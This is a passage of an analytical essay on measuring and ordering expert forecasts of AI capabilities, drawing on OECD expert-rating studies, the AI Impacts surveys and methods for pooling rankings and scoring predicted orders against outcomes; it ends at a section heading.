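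In a 2016 pilot, 11 computer scientists judged whether AI could answer questions from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which tests adults' reading and number skills. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe two days of face-to-face discussion about its 113 questions. Each question had a fixed text and scoring rules, so the experts knew what a correct answer was. They still had to agree during the meeting on what counted as current AI, and settled on systems that could be built from existing techniques with a year of development and a budget of one million dollars. They then answered Yes, No or Maybe for each question.

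The project repeated the exercise in 2021 with the same instruction, using an online survey followed by a three-hour video meeting. The reading results were encouraging. According to the OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education*, the experts' majority verdicts implied that AI could answer 80% of the questions, up from 55% in 2016. A rise was plausible because large language models had appeared since 2016. On average, 78% of the experts supported the majority verdict on a question, although a fifth of all answers were Maybe or Don't know and didn't count towards the verdicts.

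The results for the arithmetic questions were much worse. Four specialists in mathematical reasoning joined the original 11 experts. The average majority among the fifteen was only 62%, compared with the roughly 60% that coin tosses would produce. One vote often decided whether AI was rated as able to answer a question. The overall result implied that AI had become worse at arithmetic since 2016, which the OECD considered implausible.

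The experts disagreed in a consistent way. Five of them gave AI low marks on most of the questions, and another five gave it high marks on most. Their explanations showed that some had pictured a separate narrow program for each type of question, while others had pictured one system that could reason mathematically and handle similar questions from outside the test. Both groups seemed to agree that a collection of narrow programs could pass the test and that a system with general mathematical ability was still out of reach. They gave opposite answers because the instruction had not told them which kind of system to rate.

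This is the best example of the damage a loose description can do, and it shows that the loose part may be easy to overlook. Exam writers have every reason to polish their questions, but they don't need to say whether a different person may answer each one, because a human candidate answers them all.

### The new instructions

The project team responded by changing how it presented the task and dropping the million-dollar budget, which some experts had found unrealistic. Before rating anything, the experts received a document with sample questions that explained what the test measures and how, what makes a question hard, and how examiners score it. The team asked them to imagine a single system, built with existing techniques and prepared with the help of the samples, and to outline how it would work. The experts then rated how confident they were that this system could answer the remaining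 questions.

The team first used these instructions on science questions from PISA, the OECD's test for 15-year-olds. Elliott reports in *Project goals, constraints and next steps* that experts found the task easier to understand. It's less clear that they agreed more. Baret and colleagues found that ratings varied considerably in every round and that agreement, corrected for chance, was generally low. Experts still needed group discussion to clear up misunderstandings.

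The changes in agreement that Baret and colleagues report are weak evidence of whether the new instructions worked. Agreement rose in reading between the pilot and the later assessments, but the experts rated reading in 2021, before the new instructions existed. Progress in language models is a more likely explanation, since experts have little to disagree about when AI can obviously answer a question. Agreement did not rise in numeracy, but only the four added specialists used the new instructions there, and the published figure combines their answers with those of the original 11.

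The pooled ratings for PISA science were more accurate than the experts' disagreement might suggest. Elliott found that they closely matched the performance of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, which came out just after the experts had finished. When the OECD tested GPT-3.5 directly, it solved 66% of the science questions. GPT-4, released four months later, solved 84%, so the same ratings would have looked too low against it. Matching the overall share also doesn't show that the experts ordered the questions correctly, because they can be right about how many questions a system will answer and wrong about which ones.

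### Hairdressing, metalwork and the missing car

The project moved on to practical work in July 2022, when it asked 12 AI experts how confident they were that AI or robots could carry out each of 13 tasks from German and American tests that certify people for occupations such as nursing and metalwork. Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* reports average answers from 10% to 92%.

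Many of the experts found the descriptions unclear. One task asked for a 3D computer model of a part without identifying the part, which might have been a cup or a car. Another was to give a client a perm, but the description left out the hair type, which affects how long the chemicals must stay on. Experts didn't know whether to picture a general-purpose robot or a specialised one, or how orderly the workplace would be. Some searched the internet for explanations of the work. The tasks were far from their own research, so they couldn't fill the gaps from experience, as they might have with a language task.

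The experts agreed on nine tasks under the project's rule, which required seven of the 12 to lean the same way. Kalamova singles out two of the four disputed tasks, a manicure and a product design, for their short descriptions. This is consistent with experts filling in missing details differently, though two tasks are very little evidence.

The length of the descriptions seems to have affected the ratings as well as the agreement among experts. Most of the tasks with short descriptions received higher ratings than those with long ones. For example, the average confidence was 35% for the briefly described manicure and 19% for the thoroughly described hair treatment. Kalamova suggests that a short description may make work look simpler than it is because it leaves out the difficult steps. But she points out that the manicure may really be easier, since it demands less dexterity and raises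 fewer safety concerns.

If short descriptions make tasks look easier, a list that mixes lengths will place the briefly described tasks too early. AI Impacts' list mixes lengths freely. It describes winning the World Series of Poker in 11 words, but uses a long paragraph, with an example about platypuses and three references, for recognising an object from one picture.

For a second round in September 2022, the team added videos of people doing the work and a revised breakdown of each job. It also replaced the single question about each task with ratings of underlying capabilities, such as dexterity or language comprehension, on a three-level scale borrowed from the consultancy McKinsey. The experts found the videos useful, particularly for unfamiliar work. But they couldn't tell what "human-level" meant on the scale or where one category ended and the next began, and many resorted to "Don't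 know". Because the team introduced this confusing scale at the same time as it clarified the tasks, we can't tell what clearer tasks would have achieved on their own.

### Why the OECD turned to direct tests

The project had planned to repeat its expert ratings every few years. Elliott estimates that only several hundred people worldwide are qualified to give them, and each test takes several hours to rate. When the team tried to recruit a larger group for the PISA questions, 33 of the 189 people it approached completed the survey, and nearly half of those 33 were graduate students. Paying participants helped, but it made large surveys expensive.

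When the experts explained their ratings, they kept citing benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for measuring AI systems. The project therefore began collecting benchmark results to use directly. Elliott still sees a place for expert judgement where no benchmark exists because a task is far too hard for current AI or no longer interests researchers. Most forecasts of distant milestones concern tasks of the first kind.

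All of this is indirect evidence about wording, because the project changed its tests, experts, instructions and answer scales between rounds, and AI improved. A direct test would randomly give experts either a short or a detailed description of the same task and compare their answers. The OECD's interviews and discussions do show that experts misread loose descriptions and that this changed their ratings, but not how much of the disagreement a good description would remove.

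The numeracy round also suggests asking experts to describe, in one sentence per task, the system they pictured. This would take little effort and make it much easier to spot when experts read a task differently. The two camps in the numeracy round came to light only because the experts explained their answers. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that the 2016 AI survey gave a small random group an optional box for comments on how they had interpreted the task questions. But the box came after the whole set of tasks, so comments did not necessarily identify which task had caused trouble.

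### What precise wording leaves untouched

Precise wording can't give experts knowledge they lack. Baret and colleagues suspect that some of the disagreement in the OECD studies came from specialisation, because an expert on language may not have heard about recent advances in computer vision. In the study of occupations, the four robotics specialists were on average more confident than the other eight experts, but the groups were too small to show whether the difference was due to the specialists' knowledge or to chance.

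Experts also differ in how generously they rate AI overall. Across the same 13 occupational tasks, the most sceptical expert gave an average confidence of 30% and the most confident gave 73%. This does little harm to an ordering, as long as each expert is about equally generous on every task.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), superforecasters and the public gave median dates nine years apart on a question about eight-hour software tasks, even though the question specified both a success rate and the size of the work, which most AI Impacts tasks don't. They may have pictured somewhat different software projects, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap. They probably disagree about how fast AI is improving, which a task description can't settle.

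Precise wording makes experts' disagreements about a task's difficulty easier to interpret. The disagreements are then probably about AI rather than about how to read the task, and the results can later show who was closer.

### What precision costs

A precise task description can fail to measure what people wanted to know. The 2023 task of fine-tuning a language model, which means giving an existing model further training, requires an improvement on a benchmark chosen in advance. That is easy to check, but even the smallest improvement counts, whether or not the model becomes more useful. The rewritten laundry task has the same weakness, because a robot could pass it and still be unable to handle a fitted sheet.

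Some of the OECD's experts objected to the whole method because a machine's test result may not reflect a general skill. A person who does well on a reading test can usually handle many similar tasks, because the test measures a general skill, but a machine may do well because its developers prepared it for that test. One reader of Grace's 2016 request made a related point and proposed asking when a single system will be able to do several of the tasks together. Such a system may take longer to build than a separate one for each task, but it comes closer to the broad ability most people care about, and each task keeps its exact description.

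Specifying a task can also make it easier. Many of the OECD's experts said that AI could answer any particular type of numeracy question if someone developed a system for that type. The test was hard because the types were not known in advance. Similarly, the experts on occupations thought that robots would do much better in a controlled setting like a factory than in a home. Every detail that an author fixes, from the height of the table to the kinds of garment, removes some of the variety that makes the job hard.

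The author can limit this effect by specifying a range and drawing the test cases from it at the last moment. Several of AI Impacts' descriptions already do something similar by calling for new levels of Angry Birds, any LEGO set, or a randomly selected computer game. These phrases are short, and they keep the developer from preparing for a particular case.

People may also not read long entries. Baret and colleagues warn that experts will review only a limited amount of preparatory material when the rating itself takes a long time. The rewritten laundry task is more than ten times as long as the original. Four entries of that length would take an ordinary reader three or four minutes, in a survey that Grace and colleagues estimated took a median of 16 minutes. An expert who skims will rely on the label or the first sentence, so the first sentence should contain the conditions that affect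 the date most. For laundry, these are probably the speed, the mixed heap and the absence of human help. The details of judging can come last because they matter mainly to whoever later decides whether a robot has passed.

Improving a task description in a long-running survey also makes new answers harder to compare with earlier ones. A better laundry description, for example, would interrupt AI Impacts' series of answers to the old one. The team could avoid this by giving half of the respondents the old description and half the new one for a single round. With as many respondents as in 2023, each version would get about 125 estimates. The team could then continue the old series and compare the two halves to measure how much the description matters.

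## Asking experts and combining their answers into an order

Even with a good list of task descriptions, researchers must still decide whom to ask, what form the question should take and how to combine the answers. Each choice can change the order of the tasks.

### Whom to ask

An electrician knows which steps of wiring a house are awkward, and a robotics researcher knows what makes robots fail. A practised forecaster may know neither, but is used to estimating probabilities from incomplete evidence and later learning how accurate those estimates were. Few people have all of this knowledge and experience, so a survey of any one group will miss some of it.

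AI Impacts surveys a broad range of AI researchers. Grace and colleagues caution that these respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive. Cremer and Whittlestone (2020), in *Canaries in Technology Mines*, go further and argue that experts without forecasting experience or training probably give unreliable predictions. They would rather ask people about things they deal with at work. For example, a machine-learning researcher could describe the limits of the methods she uses every day, and a psychologist could name human abilities that machines lack. They add that machine-learning researchers may overrate the importance of their own areas, while outsiders often don't know what current systems can do.

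One part of the AI Impacts survey asked respondents how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they joined it. If an area covered a quarter of the distance in six years, it would need another eighteen at the same speed. The median projection calculated this way in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave when asked directly about high-level machine intelligence. A similar question about individual tasks could produce an ordering based on progress that respondents had seen themselves, but only for tasks in their own areas.

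The choice of group can change the predicted dates a great deal. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by the AI company Anthropic, found that 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The staff work close to the newest systems, but they also chose to work at an AI company and have a stake in its success, so their optimism isn't necessarily better informed.

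Groups seem to differ less about the near future. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the three groups' dates for eight-hour software tasks were up to nine years apart. But they made similar predictions of how long a task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. The groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about how fast progress will continue after 2026.

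Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, found a similar disagreement about pace among researchers. In 2018 they surveyed attendees of two mainstream AI conferences and a third on human-level AI. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks people are paid to do. The regression results imply that attendees of the human-level AI conference expected the 90% and 99% stages in about half as many years as the other attendees did. This difference doesn't change the order of the stages, but that order is largely fixed anyway, since AI can't do 99% of tasks before it does 90%. None of these comparisons shows whether the groups would agree on the order of a varied list of tasks such as AI Impacts'.

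For such a list, it seems sensible to have AI researchers and people who do the work judge each task, and then to give their reasons to practised forecasters. The forecasters need testing too, because a good record on one kind of question may not carry over to another. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the pooled forecasts in a survey about 2025 were about right on AI benchmarks but underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue.

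### Testing the experts

Calibration questions test forecasters on events that will soon be settled. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Gruetzemacher and colleagues included four such questions in their survey. Two were about self-driving cars, one was about the quality of milestones from the AI company DeepMind, and the fourth depended on where people took the survey. In Stockholm it was whether an OpenAI system would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2, and in Prague whether anyone would use faked videos to influence the upcoming American elections.

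Some of these events were still years away when the results came out, so the researchers used a cruder test that they call naïve calibration. It counts any answer of 0% or 100% as a mistake unless the person has inside information. Of the 157 experts, 41 gave at least one such answer. Whether an expert had done so helped a little to explain the forecasts for the most distant scenario, but the pattern for the other scenarios was mixed, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The test can also count good answers as mistakes. One question asked about the chance that "level five" cars, which can drive anywhere without human help, would be available by the end of 2021. None was, so an answer of 0% was exactly right.

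Experts' probabilities can be scored properly once the outcomes are known. The usual method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not) and averages the results, so lower is better. But four questions are too few to compare experts reliably. Suppose four unrelated events each have a 70% chance of happening. One expert knows this and answers 70% each time, while another knows nothing and answers 50%. The informed expert gets the worse score if two or more of the events don't happen, which has a probability of 35%. Even with twenty such questions, she does worse 11% of the time.

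These questions also test whether people can judge how likely something is to happen by a certain date, which is a different skill from ordering tasks. A survey could test ordering by asking which of two near-term milestones will come first. The answer would be known as soon as either one happened.

### Four forms of question

The table shows how the same two tasks might appear in four forms of question, and how many answers one person would need to give to cover 39 tasks.

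| Form | Example | Answers for 39 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | In how many years does a robot that folds laundry have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible? | 117 numbers |
| Full ranking | Put these tasks in the order in which they will become feasible. | 39 positions |
| Pairwise choices | Which will be feasible first, folding laundry or wiring a house? | 741 choices for every pair, or at least 154 with the best possible selection of pairs |
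| Dependency map | Would progress in folding laundry make progress in wiring a house more likely? | Up to 1,482 possible arrows |

Asking experts for dates produces the most information, but dates are also the hardest answers to draw from tacit knowledge. An expert may sense that one task is much harder than another but have no idea how many years apart AI will manage them, so she has to get a view on the pace of AI from somewhere else. One participant quoted in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explicitly assumes that the length of task AI can complete will keep doubling every four months, as measurements by the research organisation METR suggest, and uses that trend to work out dates. If many experts rely on the same trend, their dates will agree even if they haven't each thought about it independently.

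Pairwise choices come closest to capturing judgements that people can make but can't explain. The expert doesn't have to estimate dates, and each choice takes a few seconds. But a choice doesn't show whether she thinks the two tasks are one year apart or thirty, and unless the survey allows ties, she has to choose even when she has no opinion. She also makes each choice separately, so she may put A before B, B before C and C before A without noticing.

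Ranking the whole list prevents such circles because the expert sees every task at once and can move any that look out of place. But an expert probably couldn't do this carefully with 39 long descriptions. Ranking ten at a time is more realistic, although the analyst must then connect the separate lists. A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the tasks are, so those in fourth and fifth place may be nearly tied or decades apart.

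Interviews can record why an expert chose a particular order, which none of these forms does. Another participant in the 2026 interview study named two milestones for AI that does AI research. One was inventing a new method of post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a large body of data, and showing that it works on a fairly large model. The other was making the initial learning from data much more efficient. He expected the second to take longer because researchers wait longer for results. Other experts can dispute this reason, and it suggests a general rule to test, that tasks with slow feedback come later.

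### Canaries and dependency maps

Cremer and Whittlestone propose asking experts which capabilities make others possible. They call a capability that supports many others a canary, after the birds that warned miners of gas, because progress on it would be a sign of faster progress elsewhere. In their full method, experts first name the milestones on the way to some major event. Groups of experts then draw arrows between the milestones, where an arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes progress on B more likely. Finally, the experts look for the milestones with the most outgoing arrows.

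The two researchers tried part of this method on high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as AI at the level of an average adult on the abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. They interviewed 25 experts, including nine in machine learning as well as psychologists, philosophers and a specialist in animal cognition. Among other things, they asked what deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would never be able to do. They compiled a list of more than thirty missing abilities from the answers, such as causal reasoning, common sense and learning from small amounts of data.

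They then drew the arrows without the experts. One chain on their map runs from forming abstract concepts to accounting for things that can't be observed, and then to reasoning about causes. The map has two candidate canaries. One is the ability to build abstract, symbol-like representations, and the other is flexible memory, which means storing knowledge and updating it when new information arrives. They reason, for example, that a system can't keep learning from changing data unless it can retrieve and revise what it learned before.

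A map like this makes tacit knowledge much more explicit than a date does. If an expert thinks memory has to come before continual learning, someone else can ask for the mechanism or look for a counterexample. But the map gives only a partial order. It doesn't rank abilities on separate branches, and AI can gain even connected abilities in the opposite order, because an arrow means only that the first ability makes the second more likely. Many entries, such as common sense, are also described too loosely for anyone to say when AI has achieved them.

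The method also takes a lot of work, including long interviews, training in how to draw the maps and a workshop to agree on one. Cremer and Whittlestone expect a trade-off between inviting a diverse group and reaching any agreement. They also worry that a good map could help developers speed up progress towards powerful AI. Because the experts never saw or corrected the arrows, the trial doesn't show whether experts can produce a reliable map. Its two canaries are the researchers' hypotheses.

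### From individual answers to a date for each task

Grace and colleagues combine their respondents' dates in four steps.

1. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for a task. Those with fixed-probabilities questions name the years for 10%, 50% and 90%. Those with fixed-years questions usually give probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.
2. The analysts fit a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs. This is a family of smooth curves for quantities that can't be negative, with one number that sets the shape and another that sets the scale. The software picks the curve with the smallest squared differences from the stated probabilities.
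3. For each future year, they take the mean of the probabilities on all these curves. The results form a single pooled curve.
4. They find the year in which the pooled curve reaches 50%. Sorting the tasks by this year gives the order.

The second step allows answers to the two forms of question to be combined, but it can distort what people said. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that a curve with two adjustable numbers can match two of a person's answers but generally not all three. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance by year 5, 50% by year 10 and 90% by year 30. A gamma curve through her first two answers reaches 90% after about 18 years and more than 99% by year 30, which nearly eliminates the 10% chance she gave to a wait of more than 30 years. Adamczewski found that the fit was at least this poor for a minority of respondents.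 When he used curves that pass through all three points, the pooled results for human-level AI barely changed.

The third step matters more. Suppose five experts give task P chances of 90%, 90%, 20%, 20% and 20% within ten years, and all five give task Q a chance of 40%. The mean is 48% for P and 40% for Q, so P looks closer, but the median is 20% for P and 40% for Q, which makes Q look closer. The mean gives more weight to the two experts who are confident about P, while the median mostly ignores how confident they are. Neither is obviously right, and Adamczewski, who prefers the median, says he has very low confidence that it's an improvement.

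Averaging experts' estimates in years works badly because a few people name enormous numbers. In 2023, the median answer for an even chance of automating all occupations was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years. Such answers can also put milestones in the wrong order, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues' data show. Their respondents estimated when AI systems would collectively be able to do 90% of human tasks, and when one broadly capable system would be able to. The collection can't come later, because the single system would also count as a collection. The medians for an even chance fit this order, at 25 years for the collection and 32.5 for the single system, but the means reverse it, at about 65 and 61 years.

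### Why the median year is not enough

Adamczewski mainly objects to reporting only the year in which the pooled curve reaches 50%. With the method of Grace and colleagues, that year was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence in the 2023 survey. The same curve reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% only in 2110. A reader who sees only 2047 would not know that the experts see a serious chance of a much earlier arrival, or that the curve takes another 63 years to rise from 50% to 80%.

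The middle date also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. Adamczewski pooled the questions about all tasks and all occupations and found a 20% chance by 2048. In a quarter of the individual curves, the chance by that year was below 1%, and in another quarter it was above 60%. The 95% confidence interval on the published charts shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, so with thousands of respondents it will be narrow even if they disagree completely.

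He recommends giving at least two points on the pooled curve, such as the 20% and 80% years, and shading the range that contains the middle half of individual curves. For a list of tasks, this would also show where the order changes with the probability level. The chart would be more crowded, but readers could see which differences between tasks are small compared with the disagreement about each task.

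### Combining pairwise choices

The Bradley–Terry model turns many pairwise choices into one order. It gives each task a score and uses the difference between two scores to predict how often experts will put one task before the other. If tasks A and B have scores a and b, the expected share of experts who put A first is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). The difference a − b is the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, of choosing A. Chess ratings use the same idea, with game results in place of experts' choices.

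Suppose twenty experts compare three tasks. They put A before B by 15 to 5, or odds of 3 to 1, which is log-odds of 1.10. They put B before C by 12 to 8, or odds of 1.5 to 1, which is log-odds of 0.41. The model adds the two log-odds to get about 1.5 for A against C, or odds of 4.5 to 1. It therefore predicts that about 82% of experts would put A before C.

If the experts split 16 to 4 (80%) on that pair, the model fits well. If they split 10 to 10, one score per task can't describe their views. Perhaps A and C both need robots, and the experts think of hardware when comparing those two but of software when comparing either with B. In practice, the analyst finds the scores that best fit all the comparisons together, rather than adding up a chain like this. The scores also give an estimate for pairs that nobody compared, if other comparisons link them.

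The 82% measures agreement among experts, not the probability that A will arrive before C. If all twenty experts thought A had a 55% chance of arriving first, they would vote 20 to 0 for A, even though each considered the order close to a coin toss. The experts could also share a mistaken idea about A, in which case we could learn nothing about the real chance from even a unanimous vote. To learn how sure experts are, researchers have to ask for a probability with each choice. To learn whether the experts are reliable, researchers have to check how accurate past orderings were.

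In a small group, a split can also arise by chance. If experts were picking at random, a split of at least 12 to 8 in favour of B over C would occur about 25% of the time, and one of at least 15 to 5 in favour of A over B only 2% of the time. The example therefore gives much better evidence of how experts order A and B than of how they order B and C.

The AI Impacts data would support this kind of analysis, with roughly twenty comparisons per pair of tasks in 2023. An expert who expects slow AI progress will give late dates to all her tasks, but this does not affect their order. Comparing dates only within each person's answers would therefore remove differences of opinion about pace, which remain in the pooled curves. However, many people give the same round number for several tasks, so many comparisons would be ties.

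### Experiments on pooled rankings

Psychologists have tested whether a group can put things in order better than its members. In *The Wisdom of Crowds in the Recollection of Order Information*, Steyvers, Lee and colleagues (2009) gave 78 undergraduates 17 lists of ten items to put in order, such as US presidents by time in office or cities by population. The students worked alone, and the researchers then combined their orders in several ways.

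The researchers counted how many of the 45 pairs in each list were in the wrong order. The table converts their averages into concordance, the share of pairs in the right order, with ties counting as half. A random order scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1.

| Order | Pairs wrong, out of 45 | Concordance |
|---|---|---|
| Average student | 13.3 | 0.70 |
| Best student over all 17 lists | 7.8 | 0.83 |
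| Most common order | 9.7 | 0.79 |
| Borda count | 7.5 | 0.83 |
| Thurstone model | 7.3 | 0.84 |

The Borda count is a voting method that gives an item more points the higher each person ranks it, then sorts the items by total points. The Thurstone model, which is closely related to Bradley–Terry, assumes that every item has a position on a scale and that each person perceives this position with some random error. Both methods slightly beat the best individual, whom nobody could have identified without the answers. Choosing the most common order did much worse. In 8 of the 17 lists, no two students gave the same order, so the researchers had to pick one at random.

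Pooling helped most where students already knew something. For the presidents, the average student got 7.5 pairs wrong, while the Thurstone model got only 2 wrong. For the world's largest cities, the average student got 19.3 wrong, not far from the 22.5 expected by chance, and the model got 16 wrong. The students evidently made the same mistakes about cities, so pooling their answers didn't cancel those mistakes out.

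The Thurstone model in this study also estimated which students were guessing. It classed 32% as guessing the order of the Ten Commandments but only 16% as guessing the order of the presidents. *A Cognitive Model for Aggregating People's Rankings* (Lee, Steyvers and Miller, 2014) developed the approach on 23 datasets, some of which involved predictions. The pooled order was usually more accurate than most individuals' orders, and the model estimated people's relative expertise surprisingly well without being given the right answers.

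A model can combine experts' orders of AI tasks without the right answers, which may not be known for decades, but it can only learn from how those orders relate to each other. If most AI researchers share a false impression of a task, the model will tend to treat the few who judge the task correctly as poor judges. Students who try to remember the order of the presidents can also draw on facts they have learned, while nobody has learned when a robot will be able to wire a house. AI researchers' errors are probably less independent than the students' because they read the same papers and follow the same trends. The experiments are a good reason to pool experts' orders, but an order of AI tasks may turn out much less accurate than 0.84.

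### When an order is surer than its dates

The order of tasks can be more certain than any of their forecast dates, because a mistake about the overall pace of AI shifts all the dates together. For example, suppose the median forecast is 5 years for task A and 8 years for task B, and the logarithm of each waiting time follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8. Both dates are then very uncertain, with an 80% chance that A arrives between about 1.8 and 14 years from now and an 80% chance that B arrives between about 2.9 and 22.

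The difference between the log medians is ln(8/5), or 0.47. If the errors in the two forecasts are independent, this difference has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √2, or 1.13. The gap is then 0.42 standard deviations, so A has a 66% probability of coming first.

Now suppose that the errors have a correlation of 0.75 because both tasks depend on the general pace of AI. Each date is as uncertain as before, but the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.8 × √(2 × (1 − 0.75)), or 0.57. The gap grows to 0.83 standard deviations, and A comes first with a probability of 80%. A typical error about the general pace is a factor of two, but it multiplies both waiting times equally, so only errors specific to each task can reverse the order.

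The table gives the probability that the task with the earlier median comes first, for other correlations and for a smaller gap.

| Correlation of errors | Medians of 5 and 8 years | Medians of 5 and 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 63% | 55% |
| 0 | 66% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 59% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 69% |

The argument assumes that a change in the pace of AI stretches or shrinks both waiting times by the same factor. That is plausible for two tasks that depend on the same language models, such as building a website and finding a security flaw, but less so for a website and a laundry robot, because better language models may do little to improve a robot's dexterity. The two waiting times could even be negatively correlated if laboratories moved money and staff from robots to software. The assumption would also fail if new laws or a shortage of some component delayed only one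 of the tasks.

The argument depends on the correlation between errors in the forecasts for different tasks. A survey cannot measure this, because the errors are known only once the tasks are achieved. Experts who expect one task early may also expect another early, but that shows only a pattern in their opinions. The 0.75 in the example is an assumption, and anyone who uses such a figure should also show the result for lower values.

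A high correlation also can't correct a mistake about one task. Suppose experts put A at 5 years because they overlooked its hardest step, and its median should have been 12. Then B, at 8 years, should come first. With a correlation of 0.75, the calculation would still give A an 80% chance of arriving first, so the high correlation would add confidence in the wrong order.

### Reporting near-ties

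Not every position in a numbered list of tasks is meaningful, because many of the predicted dates are too close together to tell which task is harder. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Those 33 tasks form 528 of the 741 possible pairs, so most of the ordering consists of comparisons between dates in the same ten-year period.

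One remedy is to choose a threshold in advance and state an order only for pairs that pass it. The next table applies a 75% threshold to three tasks with medians of 5, 6 and 8 years, a log standard deviation of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.75.

| Pair | Chance that the earlier median comes first | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| A (5 years) and B (6 years) | 63% | Too close to call |
| B (6 years) and C (8 years) | 69% | Too close to call |
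| A (5 years) and C (8 years) | 80% | A before C |

B is too close to call against either A or C, but A clearly comes before C. A chart with overlapping bars can show this, as can a short list of the pairs that passed the threshold. Separate groups such as "early" and "late" can't, because B would have to join one of them. The 63% and 69% are also worth printing, since a reader choosing between A and B would still do slightly better to prepare for A.

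The analyst can also check how much the order depends on who happened to answer. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the respondents, allowing repeats, and works out the order again. It does this a thousand times and counts how often A comes before B. If the two tasks change places in 400 of the rounds, the survey was too small to establish even what researchers in general think about them. If they never change places, the expert view is clear, but it could still be wrong. The share of rounds in which A comes first and the share of experts who put A first therefore both need labels that distinguish them from the probability that A arrives first.

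## Checking the predicted order against what AI achieved

Two people have marked which of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey AI had done. Patrick Levermore, of the research group Rethink Priorities, did so in early 2023, and Scott Alexander published his marks that June. Both mainly wanted to check the predicted dates. Their marks can also be used to score the predicted order, but only roughly, because AI had done just ten or eleven of the tasks by then.

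### Scoring an order with unfinished tasks

Experts can predict dates fairly accurately and still get the order of tasks wrong. If they expect AI to achieve one task in 2030 and another in 2031, and it achieves them the other way round, each date is only a year out but the order is wrong. A score based on dates would penalize this mistake only slightly.

Concordance is the share of task pairs that the prediction puts in the right order, with ties counting as half. It uses dates only to determine which task in each pair came first. A random order scores 0.5 on average.

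Tasks that AI hasn't achieved yet can still help check the predicted order. Nobody knows when AI will achieve them, but it will be after the tasks it has already achieved. This is enough to check the predicted order of an achieved task and an unachieved one, but not of two unachieved tasks.

Suppose experts expected task A in 2020, D in 2022, and B and C both in 2025. AI reached A in 2021 and B in 2023, but hasn't reached C or D. The experts correctly put A before each of the other three tasks, which scores three points. Their tie between B and C scores half a point, and wrongly putting D before B scores zero. C and D can't be compared yet because AI has reached neither. The total is 3.5 points from five pairs, or a concordance of 0.70.

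A weakness of this treatment is that some tasks marked as unreached may be feasible but untried. The score can also change without any change in the forecasts, because each newly reached task adds pairs that nobody could judge before.

### Levermore's grading of the 2016 forecasts

Levermore used the answers of the respondents who had named years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a task would be feasible. By February 2023, about six and a half years had passed since the survey. A task counted as feasible if a lab could do it within a year, so he compared what AI had publicly done by that date with what the experts had expected to be feasible a year earlier, after five and a half years. He estimated that they had expected about nine tasks to be feasible, and he counted ten that AI had done.

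He then calculated a Brier score, where lower is better. For each task he rounded the experts' probability down to the nearest level they had given. For example, if they put a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten, he counted their forecast for five and a half years as 10%. This gave 24 tasks a forecast of 10%, seven a forecast of 50%, and winning at poker a forecast of 90%.

The result was 0.19 in the version Levermore first published and 0.21 in the revised version, Levermore (2023). The two versions mark two tasks differently. He first counted StarCraft as reached and explaining a game-playing machine's moves as not reached, then reversed both marks after readers, including Alexander, questioned them. The total therefore stayed at ten.

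Only one of these changes affected the score. StarCraft had a forecast of 50%, which adds 0.25 to the sum of squared errors whether or not AI achieved it. Explaining moves had a forecast of 10%, so its contribution rose from 0.01 to 0.81. Spread over 32 tasks, that increase of 0.80 raises the average from 0.1875 to 0.2125.

The experts expected AI to achieve nine of the 32 tasks. A forecaster who spread that total evenly, giving every task a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. The experts scored 0.21, only slightly better, so their views on which tasks were easier added almost nothing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them because rounding their probabilities down discarded some of the information in their forecasts.

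Levermore also tested the order directly by shuffling the forecasts among the tasks. The shuffled forecasts scored 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas of AI would progress fastest. But he shuffled only once, and his score was worse than the average over all possible shuffles, which is about 0.27 by his own rule and revised marks. About one shuffle in six scores 0.31 or worse.

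A better test is to count how often shuffled forecasts do as well as the real ones. With the revised marks, about 11% of shuffles do. With the original marks only about 3% would, which many researchers would call significant. Changing only the mark for explaining moves raises the share to about 5%, and changing only the StarCraft mark raises it to about 8%. The StarCraft change left the experts' own score the same, but it raises the share because it changes how well the shuffled forecasts do.

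Levermore's other comparisons test the pace of the forecasts, not their order. He reports that the score would have worsened from 0.21 to 0.27 if the experts had multiplied every predicted wait by 1.5, and to 0.29 if they had divided every wait by 1.5. Applying his stated rule to his table reproduces the 0.21 but gives only about 0.24 and 0.25 for these two variants, so the evidence that the experts had the pace right seems weaker than he suggests.

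His marks can also be used to calculate a concordance. Pairing each of the ten tasks reached with each of the 22 not reached gives 220 pairs. The concordance for the experts' median dates is 0.61 with the revised marks and 0.68 with the original ones.

### Two surveys and the same tasks

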